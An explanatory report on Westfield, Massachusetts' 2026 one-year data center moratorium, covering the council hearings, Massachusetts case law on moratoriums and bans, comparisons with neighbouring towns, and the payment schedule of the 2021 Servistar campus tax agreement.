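# The one-year data center moratorium in Westfield, Massachusetts (July 2026)

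## How Westfield came to vote for a moratorium

On July 6, 2026, the City Council of Westfield, Massachusetts, voted unanimously to stop accepting new data centers for 365 days. It was the second of two required votes. Mayor Michael McCabe signed the measure the next day, according to the public radio report *Pioneer Valley communities continue to rally against data centers* (WAMC, 2026). Such a moratorium gives a city time to write permanent rules. City officials said the measure would not affect a data center campus that Westfield approved in 2021, which is now a project of about $4 billion.

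Westfield is in Hampden County, in western Massachusetts, next to Holyoke. Its City Council passes ordinances, including those on zoning. A separate Planning Board holds hearings on zoning changes, advises the council on them, and decides applications for certain permits. The city owns its electric utility, Westfield Gas and Electric.

### Data centers, megawatts and zoning

A data center is a building or group of buildings full of computer servers that store and process data. Some cities are only now writing a legal definition. Rochester, New Hampshire, had none in its ordinances when its council took up a draft in August 2026. The draft, which appears in the City of Rochester's *City Council holds public hearing to discuss data centers in Rochester* (2026), covers the servers and networking equipment, as well as the cooling, backup generators, energy storage and utility systems that keep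 them running. Much of what worries neighbors, such as diesel exhaust and cooling water, comes from that supporting equipment.

A megawatt is one million watts, and it measures how fast something uses electricity at a given moment. All of Westfield draws 85 megawatts at its peak, according to Tom Flaherty, the utility's general manager. He gave the figure for *AI Hallucination?* (2025), an investigation by The Shoestring, a reader-funded news outlet in western Massachusetts. The state's largest data center at the time, in Boston's financial district, was 30 megawatts. The campus that Westfield approved would draw four to five times as much as the whole city.

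Artificial intelligence is the main reason for buildings on that scale. Training a large model uses thousands of specialized chips for weeks or months, and every answer the finished model gives takes more computation. Lawrence Berkeley National Laboratory estimated that data centers consumed 4.4% of US electricity in 2023 and that the share could reach 12% by 2028 (cited in The Shoestring's *Ban! Ban! Ban!*, 2026). The campus developers came to Westfield in May 2021, before ChatGPT existed, and some people wondered at the time whether the servers were for mining cryptocurrency.

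Local zoning law divides a city into districts and sets what owners may build and do in each. An ordinance can allow a use "by right", meaning anyone who meets the written standards may go ahead. It can also require a special permit, which a board grants or refuses case by case, or prohibit the use. Hardly any city or town in the area had written such rules for data centers. Meg Magrath-Smith, a city councilor in Holyoke, told WAMC that no community had a data center ordinance until Mansfield, Massachusetts, adopted one in late April 2026.

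### From residents' emails to the Planning Board

The events that led to the moratorium began with the 2021 campus, which the moratorium did not affect. When the council took up a long-term tax agreement for the campus that year, three committee chairs each asked to study the project. One of them, Kristen Mello, wanted to send it to the Natural Resources Committee, The Westfield News reported. She was later one of three councilors who voted against the project, which she described to a constituent as "an environmental nightmare". On October 19, 2021, the Planning Board unanimously approved the permits, according to The Westfield News.

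Little happened after that, and by December 2025 The Shoestring had concluded from public records that the developer, Servistar Realties LLC, appeared to have abandoned the campus. Interest revived in June 2026, when the mayor indicated in an update that the project was still progressing.

Mello said after the final vote that the moratorium began with emails from residents, according to *Westfield City Council approves data center moratorium* (2026), a report in the local newspaper The Reminder. She and Councilor Karen Fanion co-sponsored the original motion, and the city's Law Department and its planner, Jay Vinskey, worked on the draft.

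In February the Planning Board had taken up a similar pause on battery energy storage systems, large banks of batteries that store power for later use. City of Westfield's *Planning Board Minutes* (2026) show one resident asking about lighting, noise and the aquifer, the underground layer that holds the area's water. Vinskey replied that this was only a moratorium for now, to allow time to develop regulations, and that another public hearing would follow when they were ready. By June that pause was in force, and Fanion's Zoning, Planning and Development Committee was working on the permanent ordinance. The data center moratorium followed the same plan, and at its hearing residents again raised substantive questions and learned that these would be dealt with later.

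Mello presented the case at the Planning Board's hearing on June 16. The Reminder's *Westfield council supports moratorium to halt new data centers* (2026) describes her slides. She said that mountains surround the city, leaving a bowl in the center where people suffer more from air pollution. She also pointed to asthma rates above the state average and elevated levels of PFAS, long-lasting industrial chemicals that have contaminated Westfield's water.

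Mello therefore wanted to know whether a data center could go anywhere in the city without harming the air, the drinking water or people's health, and if so, under what conditions. She asked for 12 months so that scientists who know the local aquifer and air currents could help find out. If no safe site existed, the findings would go to the Board of Health because, as she understood it, neither the Planning Board nor the council could ban anything. She added that, because of the battery pause, any data center application submitted in the meantime could not include battery storage.

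The Planning Board unanimously recommended the moratorium. On the same day, Holyoke's council voted 9 to 4 to amend its zoning ordinance to ban new data centers outright. Mello addressed the difference in NEPM's *Holyoke bans future data centers as Westfield mulls a moratorium* (2026), a radio report that came out between Westfield's two June hearings. She said the city's lawyers had told her that Westfield could not go beyond a moratorium, and that she might have recommended a full ban if she had known of a way to get one.

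### The hearing and first vote on June 18

About 100 residents filled the council chamber two days later, and the overflow stood in the hallway. Many had done their own research and wanted to talk about data centers. Speaking for the council president, John Beltrandi III, Mello asked people to address only whether the council should pass the moratorium, not data centers in general or any particular project. Officials had to repeat this instruction several times. Mello had placed clipboards around the gallery for other comments, and she promised that her committee would consider them.

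Beltrandi applied the same rule to Paul Corey, a partner in Servistar. Corey gave his name, drew some boos and began to talk about the project, but Beltrandi quickly stopped him. Beltrandi said that if Corey could speak for data centers, everyone in the room would have to get a turn to speak against them. Corey instead asked whether the moratorium applied to the campus that the Planning Board had already approved. Mello answered that zoning ordinances cannot apply retroactively.

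Beltrandi's reason for the limit was fairness between the two sides. Fanion gave another, based on her experience with the battery pause. She said that vote was meant only to stop new applications while the city wrote an ordinance, and that her committee was gathering information only now, after the vote. Councilor Daniel Knapik asked whether written comments would still count once the council had closed the hearing. Mello said they would. She said questions about ecology, infrastructure and public health were "the entire point" of the upcoming inquiry, and that her committee would take testimony.

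The Shoestring was more critical of the meeting. Its reporter called Beltrandi "cagey" and wrote that the council "stifled" discussion of Servistar, whose campus was the only data center project then before the city. One resident told the councilors it was unclear what they were asking for and doubted that anyone in the room knew. The rule was defensible because the council was not deciding anything about the campus that night, but it left people who had come about Servistar with only a clipboard to fill in.

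Ann Mangold told The Shoestring that she wanted to know whether the city could put "a 100% stop to data centers, period", and not just a temporary one. Kathy Labrie asked whether Servistar was a real company or a corporate shell trying to sell its permit to the highest bidder. Richard Labrie had heard at the Planning Board that the campus was a done deal, but said that after some reading he believed the city could suspend or revoke its building permit during the moratorium.

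A few people disagreed. Ray Frappier asked whether this was "just another not-my-backyard scenario by the people on the north end". If so, he wanted to know when those residents would start reimbursing people south of the river for the tax revenue lost on all the projects they had stopped. His question about who bears the cost of local opposition is fair. Mello's argument about the bowl, if it holds, partly answers it, because bad air would settle on the people living in the center whatever they thought of the project, but it doesn't address the lost taxes.

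Members of Local 7 of the International Brotherhood of Electrical Workers told The Shoestring that a data center would bring construction jobs, other work and tax revenue to the region. Jeremy Dunn, the local's business manager, called it "an injection into the local economy" that could only benefit residents.

The union's side looked small in June, but the crowd at a hearing is a poor measure of what a city thinks, because turnout depends a good deal on who has organized that week. At a rally on September 15, about a hundred tradesmen supporting the campus outnumbered a little over a dozen opponents (Paleologopoulos, 2026, *As Westfield data center permit vote looms, UMass poll shows souring national*).

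On June 18, Beltrandi asked for a show of hands from those in favor of the moratorium, and the vast majority of people in the room raised theirs. The council then voted for it unanimously.

The vote was probably unanimous in part because councilors who liked the campus could let the moratorium pass without giving up anything the city had already approved. When Knapik won his council seat in November 2025, for example, he was vice president of operations at Westmass Area Development Corporation, a quasi-public agency that had consulted on the Servistar project.

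### The second vote on July 6

Governor Maura Healey gave the moratorium's supporters a new argument before the final vote. Her office announced that it would stop accepting applications for a data center sales tax exemption while it worked out "guardrails" on energy costs, infrastructure and public health. A 2024 state law grants the exemption to qualifying data centers for up to 20 years.

There was little doubt about how the council would vote, but residents packed the chamber again. Richard Labrie spoke first and cited the governor's decision. He said the pause would let Westfield set up "ironclad zoning protections and performance guarantees" before large campuses changed the community. Jessica Britton told the councilors she hoped they had noticed constituents turning up to three meetings in a row. She had held a protest sign outside city hall before the meeting, where she told WAMC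 that many states aim to cut carbon emissions to net zero by 2050 and that she wanted a pause on everything until it was clear whether data centers made sense alongside those targets.

Several speakers talked about how different this was from 2021. Donna Liese (spelled Lisi by WAMC) doubted that the room had been as full when the campus was first discussed. She credited Mello's research with showing how environmental problems already affected residents' health. Ann Ripley said the city had a bad record of checking developers' claims and asked whom residents could sue if it failed again. Kathy Labrie urged councilors she knew from church and Little League not to be fooled "by the gold they're dangling in front of you."

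Michael Roeder criticized Servistar's record, saying the company had never accepted the permits it won in 2021, bought property or formally applied to ISO New England, which operates the regional power grid. He wanted the council to call the original developers back and find out where almost $700,000 had gone. The Shoestring's findings in city records partly support him. The mailed copy of the special permit came back to the city marked "refused", although Servistar's members later received it by email. Roeder overstated his claim about the grid, because the company had entered a study of the improvements its site would need, then withdrew in February 2022.

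Another speaker, Suzanne Paquette, said that more than 230 environmental groups were asking Congress for a national pause. She also questioned whether closed-loop cooling, which recirculates its water, uses as little as companies often say. Rachelle Randall, who had come from neighboring Southwick, said that town had passed its own moratorium. She asked the council to consider how data centers affect utility costs in surrounding towns.

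Andy Montanaro asked about any non-disclosure agreements already in force or likely in the future. Companies scouting for data center sites often ask local officials to sign these contracts, which forbid them to reveal information. Beltrandi said he could not answer during public participation. Montanaro then proposed amending the moratorium to prohibit non-disclosure agreements "throughout the entire process". He also wanted the council, the mayor and every city agency to commit formally to disclosing any obligations and promises they made about data centers. The Reminder mentions no such amendment in its account of the vote.

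None of the ten speakers The Reminder names opposed the moratorium. Before the vote, Beltrandi asked Mello whether she had anything to add, and Mello said the council could not improve on what residents had said for themselves. The 365-day moratorium then passed unanimously.

### The committee's inquiry

The vote gave the Natural Resources Committee, which Mello chairs, much the same job she had sought for it in 2021. The committee is to investigate a data center's effects on ecology and public health in Westfield and its demands on infrastructure. Its work can lead to a permanent zoning ordinance that sets out where a data center may go and on what conditions. If the committee finds no safe location, Mello plans to pass the evidence to the Board of Health, which she said could extend the moratorium if it judged that public health required it.

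The committee faces what Mello called a "mountain of work" and is seeking expertise outside city hall. Mello said that scientists at the University of Massachusetts Amherst had agreed to answer questions, and she has also spoken of working with researchers from Harvard. Their involvement could also make the inquiry more credible. Mello has opposed the Servistar campus for five years and has said she might have recommended a ban, so skeptics will more readily accept a finding that no site in Westfield is safe if it rests on other people's measurements.

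It is unclear how much progress the committee has made since July. In the fall, the public argument shifted to the permit for the Servistar campus. The Planning Board unanimously denied the company a three-year extension, citing a lack of good cause, according to an October report (Porter, 2026, *Westfield Planning Board denies special permit extension for Servistar data center*). Servistar appealed to the Land Court on November 4 (Porter, 2026, *Servistar files Land Court appeal of denial of permit extension*).

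Neither step changes the committee's timetable. The moratorium expires in July 2027 unless the city extends it, and a permanent ordinance will need its own hearings and council votes. The moratorium took three weeks to go from the Planning Board hearing to the final vote, but it was a much simpler text and nobody on the council opposed it. To have rules in place when the moratorium ends, the committee will realistically need a draft by spring 2027.

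## What a moratorium is and how it differs from a ban

A moratorium is a zoning rule with an expiry date. While it lasts, a city turns away applications for one kind of development and uses the time to write permanent rules. A ban prohibits that kind of development and has no expiry date, although a later council can repeal it.

Without a moratorium, a planning board must handle applications as they arrive. An assistant attorney general described the deadlines in August 2026 when she approved new data center zoning in the town of Southborough, according to MySouthborough's *AG’s approval of recent Town zoning changes came with cautions*. A board cannot require developers to hold neighborhood meetings before they file for a special permit. It must hold a hearing within 65 days of the filing and take final action within 90 days, or the developer gets the permit by default. A city with no data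 center rules might therefore have to judge a hyperscale data center, a very large campus built for cloud or AI companies, by standards meant for warehouses.

### The reported terms and the battery pause

The Reminder reported that Westfield's ordinance bars new data centers for 365 days, so the moratorium should expire in the first week of July 2027. City officials said it does not affect valid permits. News reports did not include the ordinance's definition of a data center. The only extension anyone mentioned in public was the one Mello described, by the Board of Health.

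Westfield's earlier pause on battery storage is in Section 5-31 of the zoning ordinance. Vinskey, the city planner, suggested the pause in January 2026 while the Planning Board was reviewing a state model ordinance, according to the City of Westfield's minutes. The text, City of Westfield's *Interim Restriction for Battery Energy Storage Systems* (2026), is dated February 26.

The section first explains that Westfield paused because the state Department of Energy Resources had not finished its battery regulations, which Westfield needed to see before writing its own. It then prohibits battery storage in every zoning district. The prohibition covers any battery installation that is the main use of a site, and any that supports another use and holds at least 250 kilowatt-hours. It excludes installations of 100 megawatt-hours or more, over which a state siting board has sole control.

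The last sentence of Section 5-31 ends the pause on September 30, 2026, or earlier if the city adopts permanent rules first. Without it, the section would be an ordinary ban. The date fits the October 1 deadline that Vinskey described to the Planning Board in February, by which the city had to offer developers the state's new consolidated permit for local energy projects.

The 250-kilowatt-hour limit also helps explain Mello's remark that no data center application could include battery storage in the meantime. Data centers use batteries to keep the servers running after a power cut until the diesel generators start. A 30-megawatt building would use 250 kilowatt-hours in 30 seconds. Read literally, the battery pause was already an obstacle to almost any large data center, at least until the end of September.

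During the battery pause, the city could wait for regulations that the state was writing. The data center moratorium depends on research that Mello's committee has to organize, so it is much harder to predict when the city will be ready.

### How the law limits a pause

Both pauses are zoning amendments, so the council had to follow section 5 of the state Zoning Act (chapter 40A of the General Laws). The planning board and the council, or a council committee, must each hold a public hearing after publishing notice in a newspaper. The council can vote only after it receives the planning board's report, or after 21 days if none comes. Most amendments need a two-thirds vote of all council members. Westfield's vote was unanimous, while Holyoke's 9 to 4 vote for a ban was just enough, according to WAMC's *Holyoke City Council approves data center ban*.

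The Attorney General has not let towns skip these steps by calling a land-use rule something else. The town of Wendell adopted a licensing scheme for battery storage as a general by-law instead of a zoning by-law. The Attorney General disapproved it, partly because the town had not followed section 5, according to the Massachusetts Trial Court's *Memorandum of Decision on Cross Motions for Judgment on the Pleadings* (2026).

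Courts limit how long a moratorium can last. In *Collura v. Arlington* (1975), the Massachusetts Supreme Judicial Court considered a two-year moratorium on apartment buildings in parts of Arlington. Joseph Collura, a landowner who had applied for a building permit there, had sued. The court put the burden of proof on Collura, citing its decision in *Moss v. Town of Winchester* (1974), and decided that he had not met it. It noted that most courts accept reasonable interim zoning.

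In March 1976, Chilmark, a town on Martha's Vineyard, limited how quickly owners could build houses. A Land Court judge found the limit unconstitutional. In *Sturges v. Town of Chilmark* (1980), the Supreme Judicial Court held that a municipality may restrict the timing of development for a reasonable period while it conducts planning studies.

That left open how long a restriction could last. In October 1988, Hadley's town meeting adopted a limit on the rate of development with no end date, and Martha Zuckerman sued the town in July 2000. In *Zuckerman v. Town of Hadley* (2004), the court ruled that a municipality cannot constitutionally restrict its rate of development indefinitely, except in exceptional circumstances. Communities may have "breathing room", but only for as long as they reasonably need to plan for growth or solve a particular resource problem.

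The closest case to Westfield's is from Cambridge, where in March 1997 the city council stopped all building permits in two districts for a limited time. The chemical company W. R. Grace, which was already suing over an earlier six-month restriction, challenged this pause too. The state Appeals Court upheld the pause in *W. R. Grace & Co.-Conn. v. City Council of Cambridge* (2002), accepting that a city may need time to study a complex subject.

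By these standards, Westfield's 365 days look safe. Arlington's moratorium lasted twice as long, and Westfield has given a committee a set of questions to answer. An extension would be harder to defend. In a decision on a solar moratorium in Wareham, the Massachusetts Attorney General's Office (2022) read *Zuckerman* to mean that a pause may last only as long as the planning studies reasonably require. If Mello's committee did little in its first year, a developer could fairly question its need for a second.

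### Why the Attorney General reviews towns but not cities

No state official had to approve Westfield's moratorium before it took effect. Town by-laws need the Attorney General's approval, but city ordinances do not, according to JD Supra's *Massachusetts AGO Rejects Yet Another Municipal Solar and Battery Storage Moratorium*. This is because the statute requiring approval, chapter 40, section 32, covers only by-laws.

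The distinction makes some practical sense. Town by-laws generally come from a town meeting, where residents themselves vote on the text and can petition to put a by-law on the agenda, as they did with Carver's battery moratorium in 2022. Cities have a council that reads a measure more than once, and often a law department that helps write it. But the distinction also means a city's ordinance may get no outside legal review unless somebody sues.

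The Attorney General's decisions about towns give cities some idea of what a court would do, because the office applies the same standard as a court. In *Carver Annual Town Meeting of April 12, 2022* (2022), then Attorney General Maura Healey, now governor, disapproved two moratoriums from the town of Carver, one on battery storage for eleven and a half months and one on large solar arrays for a year.

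The Zoning Act protects solar energy from unreasonable local rules, and Healey's office counted batteries among the structures that support it. Carver had put little on record except that it wanted time to study. The office decided that this was not enough to justify a moratorium on a protected use without evidence of a threat to public health, safety or welfare. The Massachusetts Attorney General's Office (2024) later rejected a battery moratorium in Northfield as well. In June 2026, it rejected three solar moratoriums from Worthington because their time frame and scope were too vague, the Daily Hampshire Gazette reported.

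This makes the battery pause an awkward precedent for the data center moratorium, which copied it. Westfield had a better reason than Carver, since it was waiting for state regulations, but if it were a town, the Attorney General might well have rejected Section 5-31. The data center moratorium is easier to defend legally because data centers are not a protected use. Under the Carver decision, needing time to plan can be reason enough to pause an unprotected use, and in January 2026 the Attorney General's office approved a data center moratorium in the small town of Shutesbury, according to the town.

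### Greenfield, Mansfield and Holyoke

Greenfield, a city farther north in Franklin County, has a typical moratorium. Its council adopted the measure unanimously on September 16 (Schofield, 2026, *Greenfield City Council adopts one-year moratorium on data centers*). Under the City of Greenfield's *Data Center Moratorium*, the city accepts no new applications for 365 days or until it amends its data center zoning, whichever comes first. The council can extend the pause once, by a two-thirds vote, for up to 180 days, which would take it to mid-March 2028. The ordinance encourages the planning department to study the effects and propose rules. If the department proposes none in the first year and the council votes for the extension, the council has to draft its own.

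However, the text also adds data centers to the city's table of uses, marked N for "no" in all eleven zoning districts, and that row has no expiry date. If the 545 days ran out without new rules, the moratorium would end but the table would still prohibit data centers. Shutesbury's by-law has the same feature, though its title, "Moratorium and Prohibition on Data Centers", makes the prohibition explicit.

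Mansfield, a town in southeastern Massachusetts, adopted a near-ban. Hoodline's *Mansfield Pulls Plug On Mega Data Centers* (2026) dates the town meeting vote to May 5, slightly later than Magrath-Smith recalled. The by-law sorts data centers into three tiers by expected peak electricity demand, and the town will consider only those of two megawatts or less. That limit would exclude every disputed project around Westfield. Chestnut River Power proposed 20 megawatts for an old paper mill in Holyoke, a project the developer called modest. Each of the ten buildings on the Westfield campus would draw 18 to 42 megawatts, according to The Shoestring.

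Holyoke's ban applies to new data centers of any size. According to The Reminder's *Holyoke bans future data center developments* (2026), the council amended its rules to define a data center and enter "no" for it in every zone. The council also removed the phrase "the storage of data and digital information", which had let data centers qualify as warehouses, from the definition of a warehouse.

A separate section allows the Massachusetts Green High Performance Computing Center, which several universities share for research, to continue at up to 12 megawatts. The Daily Hampshire Gazette, however, reported that the ban applies only to AI data centers above 12 megawatts. The Reminder's section-by-section account, which is probably more reliable, applies the 12-megawatt figure only to the university center.

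Some supporters of Holyoke's ban don't expect it to last. Councilor Mimi Panitch wants regulations to replace it, according to Holyoke Media, and Magrath-Smith told WAMC that a study committee might lead to rules like Mansfield's. A ban can also follow a moratorium. Groton, Connecticut, paused data centers larger than 5,000 square feet for a year and later banned those larger than 12,500, according to the AI Now Institute's *Enact a Temporary Pause on New Data Center Developments (Moratoriums)*.

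The main practical difference is that if the council does nothing, Holyoke's prohibition stays in place, while Westfield's lapses and developers can apply again. The two-thirds rule makes this more important because it lets a minority of councilors block action. In Holyoke, five of the 13 councilors could keep the ban by refusing to repeal it. In Westfield, a little over a third of the council could block permanent rules, so that nothing replaces the moratorium when it expires.

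### Whether a city council can ban a use

Mello had told the Planning Board that bans were "the Board of Health's territory", as The Reminder reported.

As a general statement, this is hard to reconcile with Holyoke's data center ban, which its council passed as an ordinary zoning amendment under the same Zoning Act. It also doesn't fit Westfield's own practice. The city's zoning ordinance has a section headed "Prohibited Uses and Performance Standards", and in February Westfield's council prohibited battery storage in every district.

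The city's lawyers may have advised only that a permanent, citywide ban on data centers would invite a lawsuit. That advice would be reasonable. The planning director of Wilmington, Massachusetts, told a town committee that there was no precedent from the Attorney General's office for a total ban, according to Wilmington Apple's *Wilmington Economic Development Committee Endorses Moratorium On Data Centers*. At the time, the office was reviewing Mansfield's near-ban.

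Holyoke's council president, Tessa Murphy-Romboletti, voted against the ban and thought a moratorium would be legally safer. She cited advice from the city's law department that the Attorney General had approved a moratorium elsewhere because of its limited scope and duration. That moratorium was probably Shutesbury's. The approval was a little broader than the advice suggests, since it also covered the row of N's in Shutesbury's table of uses, but it is weak support for a permanent ban.

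*Zuckerman* concerned Hadley's limit on how fast people could develop land for allowed uses, so it doesn't settle whether a city can permanently ban a use. Zoning often prohibits uses permanently, such as factories on residential streets. A court would probably apply the ordinary test of whether the ban has a reasonable connection to public health, safety or welfare. The city wins if that connection is even "fairly debatable", a phrase the Carver decision quotes from another case. A developer's best argument might be that a total ban also excludes small centers that would do little harm. That argument would be weaker against Mansfield's by-law.

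Holyoke's ban may never be tested that way. Chestnut River told NEPM that it had no plans to fight the city, and the Attorney General has no power to review the ordinance.

Mello was right that the Board of Health has powers of its own. Under chapter 111, section 143 of the General Laws, a board of health can decide where trades that may harm public health can operate, or prohibit them in the city altogether. It would need evidence that data centers may harm public health, which is the kind of evidence Mello wants her committee to collect. But a board of health cannot amend a zoning ordinance, so unless the moratorium's text gives the board a role, "extending" the moratorium would mean issuing a separate health order.

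### Server rooms, call centers and expansions

A moratorium or a ban applies only to what it defines as a data center, and existing definitions differ on some ordinary cases. Suppose an insurance company keeps its own servers in one room of its office. Shutesbury's moratorium would not apply to that room, because the by-law covers only data centers that stand alone or are the principal use of a site. Holyoke defines a data center as a building that houses and supports high-performance servers, which might describe the office. But Holyoke's prohibition appears in a table of principal uses, so it may not apply to a building used principally for insurance.

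Greenfield defines a data center as a building where servers and the equipment that powers and cools them take up more than a quarter of the floor area, even if the company serves no outside customers. The definition counts "stationary computing equipment". Read literally, that could include a call center full of desktop computers, although a building inspector presumably wouldn't apply it that way.

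A draft ban under discussion in Wilmington exempts a server room that serves only the business on the premises and does no hosting or data processing for others. The exemption ends once the capacity of the room's AI chips exceeds a limit that the draft leaves blank. Rob Fasulo, a resident who supports a ban, warned the committee that a careless definition could hurt companies already in town, such as the chipmaker Analog Devices. Westfield would do well to include a similar exemption in its permanent ordinance.

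It would also be better to define data centers by electrical load, with floor area as a second test. AI servers draw far more power per square foot than older equipment, so a fairly small building can need a large substation and a row of diesel generators. Mansfield bases its tiers on load. The Massachusetts Legislature's *Data Center Moratorium and Coordination Council*, a statewide pause proposed by seven senators, also uses load and sets the threshold at 20 megawatts.

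A moratorium may or may not cover expansions of existing data centers. Lowell's expressly does, according to the inventory *Massachusetts Moratoria* (2026), because the main local dispute was about a 352,000-square-foot data center already operating there. Greenfield's ordinance mentions expansion as a concern but prohibits only "new construction and development" and new applications. An owner who added servers to an existing building might not need any approval that the city could withhold.

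In Holyoke, the university computing center has equipment for up to 15 megawatts but may draw only 12 under the ban. The amendment does not mention the city's other research site, a supercomputer near the Connecticut River. MIT's Lincoln Laboratory, a federally funded defense research center, runs it in two steel modules. Panitch said existing operations can continue, which should protect those modules, but it is unclear whether the laboratory could add a third. A representative of the mayor's office did not know the site existed until The Shoestring's reporter pointed it out on Google Maps.

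## The campus Westfield approved in 2021 and its tax deal

Servistar chose a site for its campus on Westfield's industrial north side, less than half a mile west of the city's airport. Home Depot, Lowe's and a grocery wholesaler already ran distribution centers in the area. In its application to the city and state, Servistar LLC (2021) proposed ten three-story data center buildings, ranging from 180,000 to 420,000 square feet. They would total 2.74 million square feet, close to the floor space of the Empire State Building. Two smaller buildings would hold gas generators, batteries and substation equipment.

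Servistar expected construction to take 12 to 18 years. It allowed 10,000 square feet of building for each megawatt of servers, which gives a total of 274 megawatts before cooling. The company planned to own the land but not run the servers. It would lease the land to a related company, Servistar DC LLC, which would put up the buildings and rent space in them to tenants.

### Why the acreage and the price vary

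The 15 parcels on the company's list total 155.49 acres, and early news reports used 155. The boundary descriptions in the same application total about 156, the figure in The Shoestring. Servistar then added a lot of a little over six acres at 77 Servistar Industrial Way, bringing the site to about 162 acres (Westfield Planning Board, 2021). Jeff Daley, the president of Servistar's consultant, Westmass, said that only 90 of the original 155 acres were developable and the rest were wetlands, according to The Westfield News' *Public hearing Thursday for $2.7B data center project*.

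Servistar priced the campus at $2.7 billion in 2021, and WAMC reported $4 billion in July 2026 without a breakdown. Higher construction costs probably explain part of the increase. The 2021 figure is just under $10 million per megawatt, and the later one is about $14.6 million. Both probably cover only the buildings and their power and cooling equipment. They would be low if they included the tenants' servers, because AI chips can cost more than the building that houses them.

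### How the land qualified as "blighted"

Property owners in Massachusetts normally pay tax on the assessed value of their property. Chapter 121A of the General Laws allows a city to accept negotiated payments in lieu of taxes, under a PILOT agreement, for projects on land that private developers are unlikely to improve without help. MGM negotiated a PILOT agreement for its casino in a tornado-damaged area of Springfield.

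The process starts when a company applies to the state housing department and the mayor. The planning board and the council hold a joint hearing, and the board then writes an advisory report on whether the land qualifies and whether the project would benefit the public. If the council approves, the mayor certifies the result and sends it to the state. The company signs two contracts, one with the city to set the payments and one with the state to regulate the company.

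In Westfield the local steps took less than three weeks. The joint hearing was on October 4, 2021, and the Planning Board voted 6 to 1 for the project the next day. (Its unanimous vote on October 19 was on the permits.) The board found that the site was both a "blighted open area" and a "decadent area" under the statute. A blighted open area is mostly open land that harms a community's sound growth because ordinary private enterprise would find it too costly to develop. A decadent area harms that growth because of conditions such as run-down buildings, irregular lots or scattered ownership.

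The board based its "blighted open" finding on poor soil, the rights of way crossing the site, the number of owners and the economic effects of the pandemic. It based its "decadent" finding on the irregular lots, the ownership and the pandemic. It also listed three earlier plans that were never carried out: a gas power plant, a FedEx distribution center and an extension of the industrial park.

Some of this evidence is weak. The board counted the rights of way as a sign of blight, but they also made the land attractive because, as The Shoestring pointed out, they carry the high-voltage lines that Servistar needed for its electricity. The board also counted potholes, litter and truck traffic from the neighboring warehouses, which are signs of a busy industrial district. Of the 18 photographs Servistar had submitted of the "Blighted Project Area", ten show roads or land next to the site or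 across the street, according to their captions.

The scattered ownership is a more persuasive argument. Mayor Donald Humason told the council that Servistar spent a year negotiating with the owners, and a developer who needed only one or two lots would have had to work around wetlands and power lines. The statute is also broad enough that a court would probably have accepted the finding.

### The council's vote

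The Planning Board's one reservation was that the public benefit "could be better expressed" if Servistar added amenities of the kind chapter 121A describes and the 40-year contract secured them. Rich Salois, an alternate board member who had not voted, told the council he doubted Servistar had offered the city enough to justify a contract of that length. He argued that setting aside wetlands and turtle habitat did not count because the company could not have built there anyway.

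Daley answered at the council's committee meeting on October 18 with seven additions, which The Westfield News' *Data Center sweetens pot, councilors vote positive report* lists. Servistar, whose project was priced at $2.7 billion, would give $150,000 once construction started, with $100,000 going to the city's technical high school, $30,000 to recreation or other public facilities and $20,000 to the fire department. It would make a good-faith effort to fill at least 20% of the jobs with city residents. It would also donate the trees it cut down, hold a computer recycling event and keep the land over the aquifer as open space, though Councilor Kristen Mello objected that nobody could build there anyway.

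The council approved the agreement on October 21 by 10 votes to 3, according to The Westfield News' *Council approves tax break for Data Center project*. Mello voted no, as did Dave Flaherty and Nicholas Morganelli Jr., whose ward includes the site. (Flaherty is not related to Tom Flaherty, who manages the city's utility.)

### What Servistar would pay

Servistar's application includes the draft contract with the city and the formula for the payments. The contract values a finished data center at $60 per square foot, whatever it cost to build. Only 20% of that value counts in a building's first year, then 40%, and so on up to 100% in the fifth year, to allow time to find tenants. The accessory buildings count at $36 per square foot and the land at about $3.3 million. Servistar would pay $36.55 for each $1,000 of the total. The values rise by 1% a year and the rate by 1.15%.

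Suppose the first building, at 360,000 square feet, has just opened. Its full value is $21.6 million, and 20% of that is $4.32 million. Adding the accessory buildings and the land gives $13.9 million, so the payment for the year is $508,730. The company's schedule continues from there:

| Year | Data center buildings open | Assessed value | Payment for the year |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | 1 | $13.9 million | $0.5 million |
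| 5 | 5 | $57.9 million | $2.2 million |
| 10 | 9 | $141.5 million | $5.7 million |
| 15 | 10 | $200.0 million | $8.6 million |
| 27 | 10 | $225.4 million | $11.1 million |
| 40 | 10 | $256.5 million | $14.6 million |

The 40 payments total $352.4 million, an average of $8.8 million a year. The first ten total $27.5 million. Servistar promised more than $11 million a year after full buildout. On its own schedule, the tenth building opens in year 11 and reaches full value in year 15, but no payment exceeds $11 million until year 27. Payments meet the promise only on average, at $11.35 million a year over years 15 to 40.

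Most of the growth after year 15 comes from the annual increases, which together amount to about 2.2%, roughly the expected rate of inflation. If all ten buildings counted at full value in the first year, the payment would be about $6.4 million. That figure is a better measure of the finished campus's value to the city after adjusting for inflation.

Even the $6.4 million depends on how much floor space Servistar builds. The payments are based on square footage, not megawatts or equipment value, so the increase in the project's cost from $2.7 billion to $4 billion would not bring the city more money. AI servers also need far less room per megawatt than the 10,000 square feet the company assumed in 2021. If the tenants needed only half the space for the same 274 megawatts, the $6.4 million would fall to about $3.4 million.

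About $90.8 million of the total would go to the state Department of Revenue as an excise, and the other $261.6 million to the city. The state normally passes this excise on to the host community, which is presumably why the Planning Board counted the whole sum as Westfield's. The excise in the schedule equals 1% of the assessed value plus 5% of the landlord company's income, which the schedule treats as only the payments its tenant reimburses. The rents from the data centers would go to Servistar DC LLC, so the 5% would not apply to them. The state's 8% limit on the owners' annual return also applies only to the landlord company, so it would hardly restrict the profits of the business.

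### What ordinary taxes might have been

The Shoestring called the payments a small fraction of what a similar project would otherwise owe. Nobody knows the exact fraction, because assessors have never valued the campus, but there are several ways to estimate it.

The simplest estimate assumes the campus is taxed on what it cost. At the contract's rate of $36.55 per $1,000, a $2.7 billion campus would owe about $99 million a year, and a $4 billion campus about $146 million. These figures are probably too high, because equipment loses value quickly, state exemptions might cover some of it, and assessors often value commercial property by the rent it can earn.

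Markley opened a 350,000-square-foot data center in Lowell in 2015 with a $77 million tax break and is expected to pay about $12 million in net taxes over 20 years, according to CommonWealth Beacon. If both figures cover the same 20 years, the tax without the break would have been about $12.70 per square foot per year. At that rate, Westfield's 2.74 million square feet would owe about $35 million a year.

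The developers' own figures suggest a higher property tax. In BusinessWest (2021), they put electricity at 50% to 60% of a data center's operating costs and property tax at 10% to 15%. A campus running at a constant 274 megawatts and paying 10 cents per kilowatt-hour would spend $240 million a year on power. At those percentages, its property tax would typically be $40 million to $72 million a year.

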